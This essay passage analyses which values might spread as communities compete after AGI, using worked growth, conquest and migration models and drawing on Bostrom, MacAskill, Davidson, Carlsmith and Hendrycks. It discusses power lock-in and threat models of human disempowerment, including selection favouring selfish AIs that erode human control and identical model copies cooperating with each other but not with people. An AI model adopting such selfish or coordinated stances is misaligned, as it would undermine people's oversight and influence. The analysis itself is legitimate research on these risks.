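No community yet relies on AI for most of its work, so the models can give only conditional predictions. Suppose AI systems come to do nearly all the research, management, manufacturing and policing that people do now, a level of AI that much of the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). The competing communities could be states, cities or settlements in space, each with its own laws. The values that spread would depend on how AI changes the conditions in the models and on how the communities compete.

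### How AI changes the conditions

Selection between communities requires that they differ, and shared AI models could make them alike. In the first worked example, the two groups had 80% and 20% cooperators. If half of everyone's decisions followed the advice of one AI model that recommends cooperating half the time, the groups' cooperation rates would move to 65% and 35%, and *F*ST would fall from 0.36 to 0.09.

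If communities train their own models, their members will act more alike and differ more from outsiders, because they will take advice from the same source. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that developers should let AI differ between communities in this way. They think AI with one set of values for everybody would provoke resistance and erode trust, since many moral disagreements persist even when people have education, information and time to think. If developers take this advice, competition between communities will have more variation to act on.

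A norm also has to last long enough for competition to spread it. If 1% of a norm's remaining followers drop it each year and nobody new adopts it, only about a tenth are left after 230 years. AI could prevent this loss. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a government that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it power over the police and the army, and stores copies of it in several places. The government can reload the original AGI to check that later systems still follow the constitution.

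Such reliable enforcement would leave free riders nothing to gain. The within-group term of the Price equation would be close to zero, so even weak competition between communities could decide which norms spread. But people would find it harder to redesign norms that had stopped working.

AI could make group boundaries weaker or stronger. Instant translation and foreign-made assistants would help people learn from outsiders. But a government could use AI to monitor what its citizens read, or to design new members who never want to leave. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A community of designed members could retain everyone, whereas even the Amish see some of their children leave.

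Growth would no longer depend on births. At recent rates, the Amish population doubles every 22 to 28 years. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that machines and factories could double about once a year after AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days. Norms that favour large families would then matter much less than norms that favour building machines or copying digital minds.

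If machines do the fighting, citizens' courage and willingness to fight would hardly affect who wins, so *a* in Bowles's formula would be close to zero for these traits. The norm of sharing food would also lose the indirect support that war gave it, because rulers who don't need soldiers have one less reason to keep their people healthy and loyal.

### Practices and aims

A community can copy what a successful rival does without wanting what the rival wants. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between labour and the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Carlsmith expects machines to eventually outcompete human labour in almost every job, but human values could still compete if they direct the machines.

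Carlsmith discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that wants happy lives and one that wants only paperclips both need resources first, so the first can use every method the second uses, and they differ only in what they finally make. If the assumption holds, competition selects among practices, but each aim keeps roughly its initial share of resources.

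The assumption can fail when a community's aim restricts its practices. A community that refuses to lie or steal can't use every method its rivals use, and one that protects fragile human bodies has a weakness that a community of machines lacks. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume. It will burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which would make no sense even for an agent that wants paperclips.

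The predictions below are therefore mainly about aims that affect how fast a community can grow, how well it can fight, or who wants to live there.

| Form of competition | Values that gain | Values that lose | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest allowed | Obedience, secrecy, readiness to attack | Tolerance, restraint in war | Lehmann and Feldman; Choi and Bowles |
| Conquest barred, growth free | Thrift, expansion | Leisure, costly care for others | The Price equation; Bostrom |
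| Free exit and entry | What people able to move want | Harsh rule, generosity to the poorest newcomers | Boyd and Richerson's migration model |
| Imitation only | Practices with quick, visible benefits | Practices with slow or hidden benefits | Boyd and Richerson's imitation model |

### If communities can conquer each other

When armies are made up of machines, the communities with the most industry and the best AI are most likely to win, especially if they keep their plans secret and strike first. Belligerence is still useful, as in Lehmann and Feldman's model, but bravery no longer is. Tolerance does badly because, as in Choi and Bowles's simulation, it brings benefits only while enough neighbours are peaceful.

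AI may also weaken one reason for mercy. In the 2019 model of imposed culture, groups came to spare the people they defeated because converts carried the victors' norms. A victor with AI could fill the conquered land with its own machines and would not need converts.

When there are few communities, a norm that gives only a small military advantage can easily disappear by chance. Suppose that 64 equally strong communities fight a knockout contest in which each winner absorbs the loser, so that only one remains after six rounds. Each has a 50% chance of starting with a certain norm, and communities with the norm beat those without it 60% of the time. The last community then has the norm with a probability of about 77%. If communities with the norm win 90% of the time instead, it is almost certain to survive.

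Gentler values could survive even a general war. Bostrom doubts that such a war would set all the ruthless communities against all the others. Alliances would probably include both kinds, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they will never change sides. A community that values leisure could then bargain for a permanent place in the winning alliance. It would need something to offer before the war is decided. The bargain would also require a way to verify promises, which nobody has built yet.

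### If they can only outgrow each other

Suppose a community starts with 1% of all resources and grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / 0.02, or about 230 years. With a lead of 20 points, this takes about 23 years.

AI could turn a modest difference in values into a lead of this size. Suppose a community's growth is proportional to the share of its resources that it reinvests. Most communities spend a tenth of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as leisure, art or care for people who produce nothing, and reinvest the rest. One community, with 1% of total resources, reinvests everything.

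| Doubling time with full reinvestment | Lead from reinvesting everything | Time to equal all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.23 points | about 2,000 years |
| 1 year | 6.9 points | 66 years |
| 4 months | 21 points | 22 years |

Davidson says that most countries' output has doubled about every 30 years in recent history. The other communities spend the same tenth in every row, but when economies grow 90 times as fast, the community that spends nothing overtakes them 90 times as soon. Overtaking them takes about 66 doublings in each case.

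Bostrom describes two ways in which such competition could eliminate most of what people value. In the first, human minds run as computer programs and hire specialised modules to handle arithmetic, language and eventually their own decisions. Those who keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted. The economy might end up full of complex and productive systems, none of them conscious. In the second, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work, because play, friendship and art no longer bring any advantage. Bostrom argues that nothing we know rules out either outcome, but he doesn't claim that either will happen.

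He also explains why past experience offers little reassurance. Some apparently useless behaviour evolved because it advertised hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Future minds may not reproduce sexually, and an auditor could inspect them directly, so they would have less need for display. An extravagant display need not be valuable either. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

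In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge objects to theories in which competition destroys everything of value, because human values came from severe competition for scarce resources. This is a good argument against the claim that competition always destroys value. But competition produced parental love in animals whose young die without care, and friendship in people who needed help in bad years. Digital minds that can copy themselves fully grown and buy insurance may face neither problem. Past competition is a better guide to their values if they still have to cooperate in small groups with partners they can't inspect.

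A more direct reply to Bostrom uses the strategy-stealing assumption. The communities that spend a tenth could reinvest everything now and spend on what they value once growth slows. They would then grow as fast as their rival, so selection would favour patience rather than indifference to their values. But the people alive in the meantime would get little of what their community values, and each generation would have to pass on a plan to spend later without spending anything itself. AI that holds a community's constitution fixed makes this more feasible. Postponement does not help anyone who objects to the methods used to grow, such as creating workers who suffer.

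Communities can lose share while still getting richer. Those that spend a tenth of their income and reinvest the rest grow 90% as fast as a rival that reinvests everything. Bostrom distinguishes this case from one in which the gentler communities lose what they have and die out. He regards even a falling share as a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported better lives. That judgement depends on how much one cares about people who don't yet exist. He also doubts that the smaller communities could protect their property forever. This is the more practical worry, since the rule against conquest may not last once one community can ignore it.

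Davidson describes a kind of growth in which size matters more than values. After AGI, communities can turn output into more AI workers, who produce more output. If nothing else limits them, a community that starts with output *Y*₀ has, after time *t*,

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* measures how well it turns output into growth. The larger community grows at a higher rate. If two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and the same *k*, the larger has 86% by the time it has grown tenfold and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. A community with 1% of output would need a *k* 99 times as high to match the growth rate of a bloc with the other 99%. Under this kind of growth, a small community with excellent norms loses to a large one with mediocre norms.

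Davidson calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Because countries trade, a country or alliance would also need more than half of world output before it could leave the others behind. He thinks the United States might reach that level. It has about a quarter now, and Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. Even then, the United States would have to stop other countries from copying its technology.

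### If people can leave

Free movement works against a community that grows fast by treating its members badly, provided they can take resources with them. If 3% of its resources leave each year, a community with a 2-point lead falls behind by 1 point a year, and its share halves in about 68 years. If nobody moves in the other direction, its long-run share of all resources is

1 − (share of resources leaving each year ÷ lead in growth)

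or zero if the loss exceeds the lead. The table again starts the community at 1%.

| Lead in growth | Resources leaving each year | Time to equal all the others | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | None | 230 years | 100% |
| 2 points | 0.5% | 333 years | 75% |
| 2 points | 1% | Never | 50% |
| 2 points | 3% | Never | 0% |
| 20 points | None | 23 years | 100% |
| 20 points | 3% | 28 years | 85% |

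A departure rate that would ruin a community growing 2 percentage points faster than its rivals would barely delay the rise of one growing 20 points faster. More than 10% of the faster community's resources would have to leave every year to keep it below half of all resources. So if AI widens the gaps in growth, freedom to leave will protect people's values less than it does now.

AI may also reduce how much people take with them when they leave a community. A skilled worker who emigrates today takes much of her earning power with her. If machines do the work, the data centres and factories stay behind, and her old community may lose little when she goes. A new community also has less reason to admit her, because it doesn't need her labour. Boyd and Richerson's migration model, by contrast, assumes that newcomers can get in and that having more people makes a society stronger.

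The values that gain are therefore those of people other communities want, probably because those people own something. Low taxes and personal freedom should do well. Generous support for every newcomer should do badly if it attracts people in need while taxpayers leave. Communities could avoid this by sharing the cost of support, or by giving everyone a stake in AI wealth that they keep when they move. With such stakes, people's moves would be much better evidence of which societies they want to live in.

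If a community designs its members to support it, the fact that nobody leaves is not evidence that life there is good. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictator would probably support the regime sincerely, because the regime's makers would have designed them to.

### If they can only copy each other

Even if borders were fixed, nobody moved, and communities couldn't expand at each other's expense, useful practices would still spread by imitation. AI could speed this up by showing a community in detail how another runs its hospitals or courts.

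Copying also limits how much a community gains by inventing something. A lead of 20 percentage points in annual growth that lasts five years raises its share of resources from 1% to only 2.7%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 1.1%. For the share to grow from 1% to half, the lead in points multiplied by the years it lasts has to reach about 460. Fast copying protects communities with different aims, because they can adopt a rival's methods before the rival outgrows them.

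Davidson thinks copying is the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world, and he expects a lot of copying by default. AI supplies mental work, but most factories, machines and workers are outside any one country. A German factory that makes robots with help from an American AI still makes them in Germany. Competing American companies would want to sell that help, so the American government would have to stop them, at some cost to its own economy. He adds that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training methods from American companies.

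A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become much rarer once AIs do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and human spies could not pose as employees. If that is right, a small country with a long enough lead could outgrow everyone else. The argument applies better to methods used inside a data centre than to robots, which a buyer can take apart. A leading community would therefore be more likely to keep its advantage if it lay in software rather than factories.

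Imitation favors practices with quick and visible benefits. Practices with slow benefits lose out unless group boundaries protect them, as Zhong and colleagues found for ways of using AI. Imitation also doesn't necessarily select what is best for everyone, since selfish instructions spread in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied.

Most aims should survive this form of competition better than they would survive other forms, since a community can copy a rival's irrigation system and keep its own religion. The result could resemble the patchwork that Leibo and colleagues hope for, in which communities with lasting moral differences live together under shared conventions and institutions. AI may be an exception, because a community that adopts a rival's AI model may also adopt the norms in its training. Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI trained on one society's manners would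 seem rude or even hostile in another. A community that uses such an AI for long enough might stop noticing that the AI's manners are foreign.

### Competition inside each community

Firms, government offices and AI systems also compete within each community, and this competition can undermine the community's values whatever the rules between communities. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection could shape which AIs become common, and that it tends to favour selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors is selfish even if it has no selfish intention, because it reduces human control.

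Because the definition is so broad, the argument covers changes that people want and nobody would call a threat. It therefore doesn't show by itself that the results would be bad. People also choose which AIs to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and they can choose obedient ones. The danger is greatest when buyers can't see the trait that matters, because selection can then erode it, as it eroded accuracy in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

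Copies of one model also have little reason to be selfish towards each other. Identical copies have a relatedness of 1 in Hamilton's rule, so they should help each other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. This undermines the expectation that AIs will act as selfish individuals, but it gives the copies no reason to help people, who are unrelated to them. A large group of cooperative copies could be a more formidable competitor than the same number of AIs that compete with each other.

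*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a similar worry without assuming that AIs are selfish. It argues that ordinary incentives could cause people to lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no single advance in AI transforms the world. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies and guards its borders with robots can neglect its citizens without losing money or security. Its proposed remedies include international coordination, comprehensive regulation and more research.

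The models support part of this argument. A government that depends on its people has a reason to serve them, because neglecting them would leave it weaker than its rivals. If AI removes that dependence, neglect is no longer a competitive disadvantage, and spending on people may become one. The argument is weaker where voters still control the government, because they can keep their share of the wealth even if their work is no longer needed, but how long they would keep that control is disputed.

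*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. AI needs chip factories, power stations and functioning courts, so if the institutions that maintain them decay, progress may slow before people lose all influence. But a community could neglect its people and still maintain its power stations, so the objection is strongest where the same institutions support both people and AI.

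Competition between communities would correct these failures only if communities that neglect their people do worse. Even then, the shadow of lower-level selection suggests that strong competition between communities can't always undo the damage done by competition within them. Rules that change the rewards inside a community, such as liability for companies whose AIs deceive customers, don't have this limit.

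### What could stop selection

Bostrom argues that a single community can't protect values that slow its growth for long on its own. It could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise conscious minds that lead full lives, but communities without such policies would grow faster. It might drop its policies early because it expects to lose. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control this competition. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that enough people share and enforce.

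His conclusion follows if competition never ends and every value that takes resources to uphold slows growth. But competition could end, or selection could become very weak, with much less than a world government.

Communities could agree to limit competition. MacAskill describes treaties that AGI enforces, in which each side can verify that the other's military and police AIs will obey the agreement. Verifying this requires understanding what an AI's internal workings commit it to, which people can't yet do reliably. Both sides would gain by avoiding wars and arms races. Davidson gives another reason to agree. If 51 of 100 equal partners can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds only two partners would be left, and since nobody knows who they will be, most might prefer to forbid the first round. But he notes that a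 shared ideology, or a binding promise not to split again, could reassure the first bloc's members.

Carlsmith distinguishes races that everyone would rather avoid from conflicts with communities that want the race itself. Agreements can solve the first problem. A community that values only growth gains nothing by accepting a limit on growth, so the others would have to prevent such communities from forming or contain them by force.

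Technology that favours defence could protect small communities without anyone having to agree to protect them. If attacking takes far more resources than defending, a slow-growing community can keep what it has for ever. MacAskill suggests that this may be true of star systems, though earlier periods of strong defence ended when someone invented a better way to attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the probability that space favours defence at about 80% and concludes that ignoring locust-like rivals would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 80% is a guess, since nobody has fought a war between star systems, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence would win.

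Communities could also settle all claims to resources early. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so Davidson estimates that using all the sun's energy could raise output about a billionfold if raw materials were no obstacle. That is only about 30 doublings, and the fully reinvesting community needed 66 to equal the others. The table extends that example until the communities use all the sun's energy, after which each keeps what it has.

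| Share that the other communities spend | Final share of the community that spends nothing | Growth of the others' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 920 million times |
| 20% | 59% | 410 million times |
| 30% | 95% | 48 million times |

The result doesn't depend on how fast the communities grow, because the number of doublings is fixed. If the others spend a tenth, growth ends before selection changes the shares much, but if they spend three tenths, nearly everything goes to the community that spends nothing. The communities could avoid this by dividing the sun's energy before they compete for it, so that the community that started with 1% would end with 1%.

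An early division of space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson gives the example of a country that briefly has 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system. In notes to a podcast on space and AI, Forethought (2026) says that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Countries might then bargain over space long before anyone can use most of it. Stopping selection then would preserve the values of whoever was ahead, and their lead may have nothing to do with the quality of those values.

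MacAskill also describes how a regime could extend a short hold on power, using ten years to secure another twenty, then using those to secure another forty, and so on. The regime is likely to last for ever only if its risk of failure falls quickly from one step to the next. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing ten steps, which would take about 10,000 years, is 35%. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each step, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. MacAskill gives reasons why the risk might fall, including better prediction, fewer new inventions that could upset the order, and rulers who don't die.

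A singleton, or regime without rivals, could be cruel as easily as kind, and Bostrom accepts that it might make oppression global and permanent. Ending competition would protect societies that value leisure and care for the weak from faster-growing rivals. But if Turchin is right that elites become selfish without competitors, it would also remove a pressure on rulers to govern well. A rule that barred conquest and fixed claims to resources, but left people free to move and communities free to copy each other, would keep some of that pressure.

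Leibo and colleagues give another reason to keep communities different. People often can't tell which of their norms are essential and which are merely customary, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. A world that fixes its rules early may preserve a useless norm or abolish one it needs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill favours fixing a process of deliberation that allows experiments, as the American Constitutional Convention did, rather than an outcome. Such a process still needs some protection from competition, because a community that stops to deliberate may grow more slowly than one that doesn't.
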